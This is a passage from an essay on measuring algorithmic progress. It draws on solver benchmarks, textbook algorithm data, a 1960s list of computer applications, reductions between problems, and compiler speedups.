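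Koch and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting two results separately. The old and new solvers both solved 105 of the 339 integer programs within a day, and on those the new solvers were about 50 times as fast, a gain of 22 percent a year. Of the 240 benchmark instances in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the field's standard collection, the new solvers solved 149 that the old ones could not, taking 104 seconds on average.

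Combining the two numbers gives a result that depends heavily on the time limit and the value assigned to each failure, even when the solvers and instances stay the same. If each failure of the old solvers counts as the full time limit, the speedup is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, the speedup is 8,125.

Faster hardware would have done little to help the old solvers catch up. Only 14 instances took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine 12 times as fast would have let them solve only about 14 more within two hours each. This small gain roughly matches the pattern in the 2ⁿ row of the first table.

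The thresholds in that table are for the worst case, but size poorly predicts how hard real instances are. By the end of the 1990s, researchers routinely solved practical integer programs with thousands of variables, according to *Operational Research* (2023), although one family of "market split" problems remained especially hard. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million subproblems. He blamed how the customer had written the model. Coverage in integer programming is therefore better measured by the share of useful instances a solver can handle than by a maximum n.

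### Old solvers on new machines

Bixby also estimated that 2015 software on a 1991 machine would solve integer programs about 400 times as fast as 1991 software on a 2015 machine. This would be hard to test because current integer-programming solvers won't run on such old hardware. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) reports this kind of experiment for satisfiability (SAT), using computers from 1999 and 2019.

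The older type of SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s, solvers began to learn from these contradictions. They identify the combination of guesses that caused each one and add a rule against it, so the search doesn't repeat the mistake elsewhere. Even the old solvers in the experiment did this in some form.

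Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on 200 instances, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance.

| Average number of instances solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 instances on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. If an instance counts as solved when any of the three solvers finishes it, both combinations solve 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites this result as background to its own estimates for AI training.

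The table also shows why dividing the gain between hardware and solvers is arbitrary. The new computer alone adds 27 instances and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138. The solvers' share is 111 if the hardware gain is counted first, but only 41 if the solver gain is counted first.

The time limit explains part of this. If an instance would take 50 times the limit, a tenfold speedup from hardware or software alone leaves it unsolved, but the two together make it 100 times faster, which is enough to solve it. Modern solvers also seem to depend on modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT competition in 2019, solved 195 instances on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than a 2003 solver solved on the new one. Twenty years of better hardware raised the total for Grasp, a solver from 1996, only from 73 instances to 76.

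Differences in programming skill could distort such comparisons, so Fichte and colleagues also tested Donald Knuth's implementations of both types of solver. His older type solved 6 instances on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one, while his learning solver went from 31 to 98. With a preprocessing step, the older type rose from 4 to 45. How much hardware contributes can therefore depend on a single software component.

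### Which instances get tested

The choice of instances affects all these results. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every instance in under a second. That collection would have left new solvers little room to outperform old ones. They also rejected many recent instances as too large for the old computer. The set they chose, drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012, lies between these extremes.

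Organisers renew benchmark sets for the same reason. MIPLIB had new editions in 2003, 2010 and 2017. Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for an instance. At first nobody can solve it, and the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time until the instance is easy, after which further gains come mostly from hardware.

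If a benchmark never changes, measured progress slows as its instances reach the end of this cycle. Replacing easy instances with hard ones keeps the measured speedup high, but the trend no longer measures progress on a fixed task. The share of instances solved can also be misleading. If organisers choose each new set so that the best solver fails on half of it, every edition starts at 50 percent, no matter how much coverage has grown.

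Koch and colleagues identify biases in both directions. Easy instances rarely enter a collection, and developers tune their solvers on the published ones, which exaggerates progress. But users avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so a collection contains few of the problems that people would like to solve but have given up on. Koch and colleagues also dropped the instances that the new solvers couldn't solve within six hours. Although 62 percent of the MIPLIB instances became solvable, the figure for all the integer programs that people would find useful could be quite different.

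Grace gives more weight to competitions than to histories compiled afterwards, and more to problems that people singled out before the progress happened. Her SAT data show why. Between 2007 and 2011, the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted instances from the SAT competitions fell by an average of 19 percent a year. By contrast, a list that the researcher João Marques-Silva compiled to illustrate progress includes an instance that took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.21 seconds in 1996.

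By her standard, the production-planning model in the 2010 report is weak evidence and the SAT competitions are much better. However, Grace averaged only instances that were solved in both years. This keeps newly solvable instances from distorting the speedup, but it also excludes any gain in coverage from the 19 percent. Her figure differs from Marques-Silva's partly because of selection and partly because they were measuring different things.

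Her data on factoring, or splitting a number into primes, illustrate another difficulty. The largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. Over the last two decades of that period, the computing time spent on a record grew about ten-thousand-fold. Researchers handled larger inputs partly because they were willing to use more machines for longer, so the record alone doesn't show how much of the growth came from better algorithms.

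### Approximate answers

People often accept a nearly optimal solution when they can't get the best one. During a search, an integer-programming solver keeps track of its best solution so far and of a limit that no solution can beat, so the user knows how far from optimal the current one could be. Bixby reported that Gurobi found proven optimal solutions for 75 percent of 3,550 test models. For another 14 percent, its best solution was within 10 percent of the limit. Coverage was therefore 75 percent, or 89 percent if solutions within 10 percent of the limit are good enough.

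An approximation algorithm guarantees a maximum error for every input. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Li and colleagues cite one instance with 85,900 stops that took 136 years of processor time to solve exactly. They also describe an approximation algorithm that takes about n³ steps for n stops and finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. At a trillion steps a second, it would take about 11 minutes for 85,900 stops, ignoring constant factors.

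Their survey covers 118 textbook problems, about a fifth of which have benefited substantially from approximation. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems, meaning those whose best exact methods take more than polynomial time, have a polynomial-time approximation. The share of all problems with a linear-time method rises from 35 to 43 percent. Gains tend to be either enormous or negligible, with no noticeable speedup for 85 to 90 percent of problems at the input sizes tested. Allowing a larger error makes little difference.

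These shares could still grow. Li and colleagues found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the problems. Some of these have yes-or-no answers, so there is nothing to approximate, but others may not have attracted enough interest.

Whether an approximate answer solves the same problem depends on what the user asked for. For example, bisection can approximate the square root of 2, which lies between 1 and 2. The midpoint, 1.5, squares to 2.25, which is too large, so the root must be in the lower half. After 20 such halvings, the remaining interval is less than a millionth wide. No finite decimal equals the root exactly, so anyone who wants it in decimals must accept some error. A faster method with the same error is therefore an ordinary speedup on the same problem.

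For a delivery company, however, a route 50 percent longer than necessary could cost more in fuel than it saves in computing. The guarantees are weaker still for set cover, which asks for the fewest sets that together include every item, such as the fewest fire stations that put every house within reach. The known limit on approximation is a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of items. For a million houses, a solution within that limit could use about 14 times as many stations as necessary. Few cities would accept that, although results on real maps may be much better than the guarantee.

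We can count these cases most clearly by treating the permitted error as part of the problem. Finding a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest is then a separate problem, and the first fast method for it widens coverage. Li and colleagues instead divide the number of steps in the best exact algorithm by the number in the best approximate one. This ratio helps someone decide which to run, but it combines the effect of a better method with the effect of an easier problem.

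They also argue that if few textbook problems have approximations with guarantees, many of the approximations that neural networks learn will probably lack them too. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that the networks will usually fail. SAT solvers have no useful guarantee on their worst-case running time either, but they solve many large industrial instances.

### Does hardware drive algorithms?

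Hanson's hypothesis that better hardware leads to better algorithms has two versions. In the first, described earlier, faster machines let researchers try more ideas. In the second, the better algorithms already exist but have so much overhead that they are only worthwhile on larger inputs, so users switch to them as hardware improves. He noted that if hardware drives algorithmic progress, subsidies should go to hardware research, since better algorithms would follow anyway. The second version is close to the sceptics' doubt that newer algorithms would have helped on older, smaller inputs.

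A crossover calculation can test this. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 100 n log₂ n, so the new method's constant factor is a hundred times as large. They take the same number of steps when n / log₂ n = 100, at n = 996.

| Budget in steps | Largest n, old method | Largest n, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 31 | 4 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| 10⁹ | 31,622 | 526,000 |
| 10¹² | 1,000,000 | 352 million |

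With a budget of a thousand steps, the new method handles smaller inputs than the old one, and at a million steps the two handle inputs of the same size. At a trillion, the new method handles inputs 352 times as large. If machines improve from the second row to the fourth over some period and users switch methods during it, algorithms will appear to have improved rapidly, even if the new method was published before the period began.

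A hundredfold increase in the constant is unusually large, though. Sherry and Thompson found that in most textbook families, the constant hardly changed between the first algorithm and the last. In the worst case, merge sort needs fewer comparisons than bubble sort for any list of four or more names, so it would have helped on almost any list that people sorted by computer.

The crossover comes at a much larger input size when the two growth rates are close. Suppose a new method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.8 but has ten times the constant factor. It is faster only when n^0.2 exceeds 10, or above n = 100,000. With a budget of 10¹² steps, the old method can handle inputs only up to n = 10,000, and the new one is slower at every size in that range. After the thousandfold hardware gain in the first table, both methods reach exactly 100,000, and with any further gain the new one can handle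 larger inputs than the old. Hanson's second version fits cases like this and also AI training, where, as noted earlier, one study found much larger efficiency gains at large scale.

Solver records support the sceptics on easy instances. Grace compared random SAT instances of the same types between competitions. At the 25th percentile of difficulty, solving times rose 57 percent over two years for types that had taken less than a second, and fell 88 percent for types that had taken more than 100 seconds. Some of this difference is noise, because each competition draws new random instances, and a type that looked easy by luck will tend to look harder the next time. But extra overhead in the newer solvers would produce the same pattern. In integer programming, Koch and colleagues found no instance on which the new solvers were slower, although they excluded most instances that the old solvers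 had solved in under ten seconds.

The objection fails for harder instances, because people already had plenty of them. According to Bixby, practitioners in the mid-1980s considered an airline's linear program with 6,711 variables "unsolvable", whereas solvers now regularly handle models with millions of variables. The SAT experiment supports the same conclusion, since the new solvers finished 94 instances on the 1999 computer and the old ones only 53.

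The evidence on Hanson's first version is mixed. Bixby writes that the computers of the 1970s let developers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. In the 1960s, one leading program stored its data on tape, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another. Larger machines removed that restriction.

However, Hanson's explanation also implies that algorithms for single processors should improve more slowly once single processors do. *Designing a Digital Future* reported in 2010 that single processors were already improving more slowly. Work on exact textbook algorithms had peaked in the 1970s. Integer-programming solvers were still improving with every release in 2020, although Koch and colleagues considered the gains from hardware mostly exhausted by then.

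The largest jump in Bixby's data is also hard to attribute to hardware. In 1998, a new version of CPLEX was ten times as fast as the previous one on the same machines. Its developers had gone through about thirty years of published theory, including work on cutting planes, and built in as many of the ideas as they could. Other researchers had already added some of these ideas to commercial solvers in the 1980s and solved practical models that had seemed intractable. Computers were fast enough to benefit then, but the solvers on sale kept using methods from the 1970s.

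## New problems and the reuse of old methods

CPLEX's developers built old theory into their solver, and their customers used it mostly on models they already had. Progress can also start with a problem that nobody has given to a computer before. The first algorithms in the textbook data are one record of such problems, and they became rarer after the 1970s. Another record, a list of computer applications that an American trade magazine kept through the 1960s, more than quadrupled in eight years. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts as a problem.

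### First algorithms in the textbook data

Sherry and Thompson recorded 276 advances, of which 113 (41 percent) are the first algorithm for a problem and 163 are later improvements. The 41 percent share mostly follows from how the data are organised, so it doesn't directly measure how much progress came from new problems. Every family has exactly one first algorithm, so the share depends only on the average number of improvements per family. If nobody had ever improved on a first algorithm, the share would be 100 percent, however few problems researchers had solved.

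The number of new families per decade better measures how fast the list of problems grew. Researchers started 23 families in the 1970s, a fifth of the total, and the rate fell in later decades.

Some of that fall would appear even if the true rate had stayed the same, because a new problem takes time to get into textbooks. Suppose researchers pose 20 lasting problems every decade, and each decade's textbooks add a quarter of the problems that earlier books left out. By the end of the 2010s, a problem from the 1970s has had five chances to get into a textbook, while one from the 2010s has had only one. The textbooks would then list about 15 problems from the 1970s, 9 from the 2000s and 5 from the 2010s.

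The selection rules also leave out whole types of problem. Sherry and Thompson relied on recent university syllabuses, so they missed subjects that had already dropped out of the curriculum. They also required exact answers, which excludes tasks such as finding the parts of a photograph that might be edges, where the right answer has no exact definition. Their data therefore don't capture any growth in problems of this kind.

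The boundaries between families also matter. In the sequence bubble sort, merge sort and counting sort, for example, counting sort can form its own family because it makes no comparisons.

| How the three algorithms are grouped | First algorithms | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One family for all sorting | 1 | 2 |
| Separate families for comparing and counting | 2 | 1 |

The same three inventions count mostly as faster solutions in the first row and mostly as new problems in the second. Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the research, put all 25 of its sorting algorithms in one family. The published version has 18 in comparison sorting alone. The draft recorded 310 advances across 128 families, so the first algorithm in each family accounted for 41 percent of the total, the same share as in the published version. Regrouping can therefore reverse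 the result for a single subject without changing the overall share.

The first algorithm for a problem may also be too slow to use. According to Sherry and Thompson, it is often a brute-force method, and in about 35 families (31 percent) it takes at least exponential time. In about 15 families, mostly ones that started with such a slow algorithm, a later improvement made large inputs feasible. If an advance counts as wider coverage only when it first makes a problem practical at moderate sizes, the total is the 78 first algorithms that were faster than exponential, plus those 15 or so improvements. That is about a third of the 276 advances, compared with 41 percent when every first algorithm counts.

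### A magazine's list of applications

In January 1960, the magazine Computers and Automation (1960) printed a list of just over 310 types of computer application. The entries include payroll accounting, mail sorting, gasoline blending, automatic control of subways, crime prediction, weather forecasting and the design of cams. The magazine invited readers to send additions and corrections, and published longer versions in later years.

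In Computers and Automation (1968), the editor, Edmund Berkeley, explained how his staff compiled the list. Throughout the year they looked for reports of applications. If one seemed new and wasn't on the list, they wrote it on a card. Each May they merged the cards into the old list and edited the result. Berkeley also gave the number in the list's title for each year, which is always a rounded minimum, such as "over 300".

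| 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

This is average growth of 21 percent a year. Berkeley thought the true number in 1968 was at most a third to a half higher, and put it at around 2,000. The gaps in the list wouldn't affect the growth rate if the staff found the same share of applications every year, but if they got better at finding applications, the true growth was slower.

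Some evidence suggests that the counts depended partly on how hard the staff looked for entries. The list didn't grow in 1961, then gained 200 entries in 1962. The magazine's separate directory of computer organisations jumped by even more, from 375 entries in 1956 to 830 in 1957, then fell to 740 in 1958. In *The Computer Directory and Buyers' Guide, 1964* (1964), the editor explained that in some years the staff had worked hard to find new organisations, some of which perhaps weren't in the computer field at all.

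The unit in the title also changed. From 1960 to 1965 the lists covered "areas of application", but *The Computer Directory and Buyers' Guide, 1967* (1967) listed "Over 1200 Applications of Computers". One area can contain many applications, so the change could raise the number without any new use of computers. However, Berkeley treated all nine numbers as one series, and the series shows no visible break. The list grew by 22 percent a year from 1960 to 1965 and by 21 percent a year from 1965 to 1968.

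A bigger difficulty is that entries had no fixed scope. In 1960, medicine had two entries, anaesthesia control and the diagnosis of disease. *The Computer Directory and Buyers' Guide, 1963* (1963) listed 54. Some of the additions were clearly new, such as an artificial hand and the recording of fetal heartbeats. But diagnosis alone now had several overlapping entries, including "diagnostic possibility listing", "probability in medical diagnosis" and "symptom-disease complexes". Statistics grew from 8 entries to 24, partly because the list now separated two versions of the t-test, a standard way of comparing averages that dates from 1908.

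An entry could also appear long before computers did the job well. The 1960 list included translation between languages. In the same issue, Computers and Automation printed a sample from a program at Birkbeck College in London, which translated scientific French with a vocabulary of 200 to 300 words. One sentence in the sample began, "One has meanwhile obtained of results of most high interest". Diagnosis of disease was on the list from the start, yet in 1968 Berkeley placed it among the "semi-applications" of computers.

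Improvements to an existing application didn't change the list's total. In 1967 the list described computer chess as "rudimentary play". In 1968, after Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the staff changed this to "excellent play", but chess still counted as one entry.

Berkeley's 1968 editorial also listed "nonapplications", things computers didn't do, such as driving a car, understanding spoken words, summarising a ten-page report in three paragraphs, composing an editorial and changing a baby's diapers. AI systems now do most of these. Few of these tasks can be stated exactly and have a provably correct answer, so this progress would add almost no families to Sherry and Thompson's textbook data, even if they had used the newest books.

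### Many applications of one method

The magazine's list could grow much faster than the list of textbook problems because one method can have many applications. In 1963 the magazine's list had separate entries for mixing livestock feed, fertiliser, packaged meat and gasoline, which can all be versions of the same calculation.

Suppose a farmer wants 100 kilograms of feed with at least 25 percent protein. Corn costs 10 cents a kilogram and is 10 percent protein. Soybean meal costs 30 cents a kilogram and is 40 percent protein. The cheapest mixture uses just enough meal to meet the protein requirement. It contains 50 kilograms of each ingredient and costs $20.

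Now suppose a refinery wants 100 barrels of gasoline with an octane rating of at least 90. It can mix one stream that costs $60 a barrel and is rated 80 with another that costs $90 a barrel and is rated 100. If the rating of a mixture is the average of its parts, which is roughly true, the cheapest choice is 50 barrels of each, for $7,500. The refinery has the same problem as the farmer, with octane in place of protein.

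Both are linear programs, because the costs and requirements are weighted sums. Anyone can solve them by hand with two ingredients, but fifty ingredients and thirty requirements take a solver, and the same solver works for both problems. Oil companies were using linear programming to blend aviation fuel by the early 1950s, only a few years after Dantzig invented the simplex method.

The magazine's staff classified linear programming inconsistently, putting it under mathematics in 1960 and under office work in 1963, alongside payroll and purchase orders. They listed other general methods under more than one field. Curve fitting appeared under both aeronautical engineering and mathematics, and by 1963 the stress on pipes appeared under the oil industry, hydraulic engineering and mechanical engineering.

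The number of applications can therefore grow for decades while the number of underlying problems hardly changes. In 1960, a program that found the cheapest feed mixture was a new capability for a feed producer, but a theorist would have recognized it as an instance of a problem that Dantzig had solved in 1947. According to the 1967 directory, the world had 52,460 general-purpose digital computers, and each new type of customer could add entries to the list without anyone inventing an algorithm.

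### Translating one problem into another

The feed and gasoline problems already have the same form. Other problems look quite different and need a translation, which computer scientists call a reduction. A user translates the problem into one that a solver accepts, runs the solver, and translates the answer back.

For example, a school has to schedule exams in algebra, biology and chemistry, using one morning slot and one afternoon slot. Some students take both algebra and biology, and some take both biology and chemistry, so neither pair can share a slot. The school can turn this into a satisfiability (SAT) problem:

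1. Introduce a true-or-false variable for each exam. Let *a* be true if algebra is in the morning and false if it is in the afternoon, and define *b* and *c* the same way for biology and chemistry.
2. Write the rule that algebra and biology can't both be in the morning as "not *a* or not *b*". Write the rule that they can't both be in the afternoon as "*a* or *b*".
3. Write the same two rules for biology and chemistry: "not *b* or not *c*", and "*b* or *c*".
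4. Ask a SAT solver for values that make all four rules true. One answer is *a* true, *b* false and *c* true.
5. Translate this back into a timetable, with algebra and chemistry in the morning and biology in the afternoon.

If another student takes both algebra and chemistry, the school needs two more rules, "not *a* or not *c*" and "*a* or *c*". No values satisfy all six rules, because at least two of the three exams must share a slot and every pair has a conflict. When a SAT solver reports that no solution exists, the school knows it needs a third slot.

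With more than two slots, the school can use a separate variable for each combination of exam and slot. For 500 exams, 20 slots and 10,000 conflicting pairs, this takes 10,000 variables and 200,500 rules. 500 of the rules give every exam at least one slot, and the other 200,000 stop each conflicting pair from sharing any of the 20 slots. If the solver gives an exam two slots, the school can use either one. A short program can write out the rules almost instantly, so nearly all the difficulty is in solving them.

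Whoever writes this translation doesn't need to invent a way of searching through timetables. Any later advance in SAT solving also helps the school, even if it came from research unrelated to exam timetabling.

### Karp's 21 problems

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, it can also translate the problem of finding one into satisfiability in polynomial time. A year later, Richard Karp published reductions connecting 21 problems, including satisfiability, integer programming, job scheduling, set cover and graph colouring.

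One of his reductions connects two problems about networks, clique and node cover. A clique is a group whose members are all linked to each other, such as party guests who all know each other. A node cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat all know each other, Dan knows only Cat and Eve, and Eve knows only Dan. A network that links every two strangers has five links: Ann–Dan, Bob–Dan, Ann–Eve, Bob–Eve and Cat–Eve. Every link includes Dan or Eve, and no single person is on all five, so Dan and Eve form the smallest node cover. Ann, Bob and Cat have no links between them, so they all know each other and form the largest clique. In general, the people outside a smallest node cover of the network of strangers form a largest clique, so a program that finds one also finds the other.

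Karp used his reductions mainly to show that problems were hard. He translated satisfiability, directly or through other problems, into each of the other 20, which showed that they are all NP-hard. Solving a problem with a SAT solver requires a translation in the opposite direction, from the problem into satisfiability. Cook's theorem guarantees that one exists for all 21.

For many years, researchers mostly used these results to decide which problems to stop trying to solve exactly. As SAT solvers improved from the late 1990s on, people could translate a difficult scheduling problem into satisfiability and expect the solver to succeed. The underlying theory was about 25 years old by then, and faster solvers made it useful.

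Reductions also make it harder to say how many problems there are. Karp's 21 problems would count as 21 families if each had its own textbook entry. In terms of polynomial time they are all equivalent, because a fast method for one gives a fast method for all. But they differ in practice, since translating one problem into another can make the input much larger or hide structure that a specialised method could use. For example, sorting a list of names can be written as a linear program with one variable for each combination of a name and a position. A million names would then need a trillion variables, whereas merge sort needs about 20 million comparisons.

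### What shared solvers made possible

Chip designers use SAT solvers to check that a redesigned circuit still does the same thing as the old one. They join the two circuits and ask the solver whether any input makes the outputs differ. If the solver finds one, the designers have a concrete example of the error. If it proves there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

Suppose the circuit adds two 64-bit numbers. Its 128 input bits allow 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A solver can often rule out huge numbers of inputs at once, because many fail to produce a difference for the same reason. Some circuits may still be hard for a solver, and multipliers are notoriously so.

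Mathematicians have used the same solvers on open questions. One was whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For the smallest such triple, 3, 4 and 5, the two rules are that at least one number is red and at least one is blue. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek wrote these rules for every triple up to a given limit and ran a SAT solver on them. They found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. The researchers had to develop a good way to split the search into smaller parts, but they didn't need a new kind of solver.

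Airlines, hospitals and sports leagues translate their scheduling problems into integer programs in a similar way. For an airline, each variable can stand for one possible sequence of flights for a crew. Every flight must have exactly one crew, and the goal is to minimise total cost. A hospital can use the same kind of model for nurses and shifts.

These cases combine both kinds of progress. A new translation extends coverage without a new solving method, and a faster solver reduces the time needed for every problem already translated. A faster solver can also make a translation practical for the first time. If an airline needs a schedule by morning, cutting the running time from three days to three hours makes the model usable. For a school whose timetable already took one minute, the same speedup saves less than a minute.

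A tally by problem would count such an improvement to a SAT solver once, and Sherry and Thompson would not count it at all if the worst case stayed exponential. A tally by application could count hundreds of speedups. Both tallies would be accurate, but treating each application's speedup as a separate discovery would greatly overstate the amount of new algorithmic work.

Some applications gain more than others from a faster solver. Part of a program's time goes into preparing the translation, and a faster solver doesn't shorten that part. If the preparation takes 10 seconds and the solver 90, a tenfold improvement in the solver cuts the total from 100 seconds to 19, a speedup of 5.3. The gain also depends on the structure of the rules. A new cutting plane may greatly speed up solving one company's integer program and have no effect on another's.

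Reductions can also carry speedups from one easier problem to another. Through the reductions described earlier, the 2026 algorithms for 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths led to dozens of further theoretical records, though the gains are just as tiny.

### Why a problem has so many algorithms

The number of methods for a problem can keep growing after its speed record stops improving. An average textbook family has about eight algorithms, and only about 2.4 of them, counting the first, set a record for asymptotic complexity when they appeared.

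Even eight probably undercounts the available algorithms, since Sherry and Thompson left out most methods for special cases and all approximate and quantum algorithms. The average also depends on how they drew the boundaries, and it was 6.2 in their earlier draft. Later improvements averaged about 1.4 per family in both versions.

Some algorithms exist because they are easier to understand or prove correct. In 1982, the year that Kadane's method for maximum subarray appeared, David Gries published another linear-time method, which Sherry and Thompson don't count as an improvement. Gries used the problem to demonstrate a standard strategy for developing loops in programs, the subject of his paper. A programmer who can derive an algorithm step by step is less likely to get it wrong, but counting the steps an algorithm takes doesn't measure this advantage.

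Some algorithms save memory rather than time. Merge sort normally needs space for a second copy of the list. Heapsort, from 1964, rearranges the list in place and needs only a small, fixed amount of extra memory. Its worst-case running time grows as n log n, the same as merge sort's, but on a machine whose memory is nearly full, it may sort a list that merge sort can't. Heapsort can therefore widen coverage without improving asymptotic running time.

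Many methods exploit some property of typical inputs. Insertion sort takes each name in a list in turn and moves it back past any names that should come after it. It is far slower than merge sort on a list in random order. But if a list of 1,000 names is in order except for ten pairs of neighbours that have swapped places, insertion sort needs at most 1,009 comparisons, one for each name after the first and up to ten more for the swaps. Ordinary merge sort makes about 5,000 because it still splits and merges the whole list. Someone who adds a few names to a sorted list every day would choose insertion sort, even though merge sort is faster in the worst case.

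Gains on special cases can be much larger. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. In many applications, nearly all the entries are zero. If every row of both matrices has only five non-zero entries, a program that skips the zeros needs 25,000 multiplications, because each of the 5,000 non-zero entries in the first matrix is multiplied by the five in the matching row of the second. This 40,000-fold speedup is available only for such matrices.

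A family can also gain new methods when people accept inexact solutions. For optimal search trees, Sherry and Thompson credit T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker with an n log n method in 1971, the same year as Knuth's, and it is still the fastest exact method. Linear-time methods followed in 1989 and 1995, but they don't guarantee the best tree, so the data include no improvements for this family after 1971.

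Having several methods can produce a speedup even if none is better than the others overall. Suppose one method takes a minute on half of all inputs and an hour on the rest, and another is fast exactly where the first is slow. Each takes 30.5 minutes on average and an hour in the worst case. A program that alternates between them and stops as soon as either finishes takes about two minutes on every input, so it is about 15 times as fast on average as either method alone. Comparing the two methods' average or worst-case times would show no progress from the second.

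## Programming languages, compilers and libraries

Most programmers would call routines from a library, a collection of ready-made code, rather than write that alternating program or even a merge sort themselves. A compiler then translates the program into the basic instructions that the processor carries out. Better languages, compilers and libraries can each improve a program in a different way, even if its author has learned nothing new about algorithms.

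Suppose a programmer sorts a million names with bubble sort, which takes 83 minutes on the laptop from the earlier examples. A compiler that makes the code run three times as fast cuts this to 28 minutes, an ordinary speedup. A more convenient language might let the programmer write the sort in ten minutes instead of a day, which saves labour but no running time. A library lets the programmer use merge sort, which takes 0.2 seconds, even if they have never heard of it.

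### Proebsting's law

Compilers speed up a program by rewriting it without changing its results. If a loop works out the same tax rate for each of a million prices, the compiler can move that calculation out of the loop so that it runs only once. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compiler optimization double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4 percent a year. His tongue-in-cheek "law" was a counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

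Proebsting suggested compiling the same program with the compiler's optimisations on and then off, and comparing the running times. He assumed a ratio of about 4 after 36 years of research, which amounts to one doubling every 18 years.

Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, ran this test on SPEC95, a standard set of benchmark programs, using a 600-megahertz workstation. Eight of the programs, including a Go player and a file compressor, mostly handle whole numbers, and another nine do scientific calculations with decimals. Scott measured the unoptimised speeds himself and used the manufacturer's best published results for the optimised ones. The yearly rates below spread each average over the 45 years since 1955, the year he gives for the start of compiler research.

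| Type of program | Average speedup | Range | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number | 3.3 | 2.4 to 5.0 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Scientific | 8.1 | 3.5 to 17.3 | 4.8% | 15 years |

Scott concluded that the law was probably true and actual gains somewhat smaller than it predicted, since integer programs had gained only a factor of 3.3 in 45 years. Hardware was improving by about 60 percent a year at the time.

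The figure for scientific programs is the less reliable of the two. Two of the nine programs sped up about 17-fold, and without them the average falls to 5.6. Scott also used a different compiler for the unoptimised versions, so part of the speedup may come from the difference between compilers. The figure for whole-number programs is biased downwards. Even with optimisation off, the manufacturer's compiler used some techniques for producing good code, so its unoptimised versions were faster than a naive compiler's would have been.

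The test also can't show when the gains came, because it measures the total effect of one compiler's optimisations and divides it by an assumed number of years. Counting from the mid-1960s instead of 1955 raises the annual rate for whole-number programs from 2.7 to about 3.5 percent.

Arseny Kapoulkine's *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) compares two versions of LLVM, a widely used compiler system, from April 2010 and August 2020. Kapoulkine compiled the same library for processing 3D models with each version, then timed twelve of its routines on the same machine. Code compiled with the newer version was about 13 percent faster on average. It took 26 percent less time in the best case and 5 percent more in the worst. Compiling with optimisations took more than twice as long with the newer version.

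Proebsting's law predicts a factor of about 1.5 over that period. At the measured rate, doubling would take almost 60 years. Kapoulkine calls the test unscientific. The library's developers had also already tuned its code by hand, which left the compiler less to improve, so sloppier code might have gained more.

Racket, a descendant of the language Lisp, improved much faster. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021) reports the time that a 2004 version and a 2021 version took to draw a fractal:

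| Version of Racket | Program | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Old code | 18.57 seconds |
| 2021 | Old code | 1.18 seconds |
| 2021 | Code using newer features | 0.26 seconds |
| 2021 | Newer code on several cores | 0.13 seconds |

The old code became 15.7 times as fast, a doubling every 4.3 years. This is only one benchmark, but it shows that compiler developers can exceed Proebsting's rate. The developers had completely changed how Racket worked between the two versions. An implementation that starts out much slower than the processor allows has room for such gains, while LLVM's optimised code for a hand-tuned library probably had little.

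Rewriting the program to use newer features gave another factor of 4.6. Old code can't benefit from features added after it was written, so tests like Kapoulkine's miss this part of the progress. Scott quotes the computer scientist Bill Pugh as saying that optimisation is valuable when it lets programmers use convenient high-level constructs efficiently. The benefit may then be shorter programs that run no faster than before.

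### Multiplying matrices in Python and C

The choice of language can matter far more than the age of the compiler. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that better software, algorithms and hardware design will have to replace shrinking transistors as the source of faster computing. Their main example is multiplying two large matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, moving the calculation from Python to C made it 47 times as fast, and full tuning made it 62,806 times as fast as the original.

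A version of the example from lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has somewhat different figures but lists every step. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) and FastCode (2024) both reproduce it. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the machine has 18 processor cores.

| Version | Time | Speedup over previous version | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
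| Python | 5.8 hours | | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 19 minutes | 2.1 | 18 |
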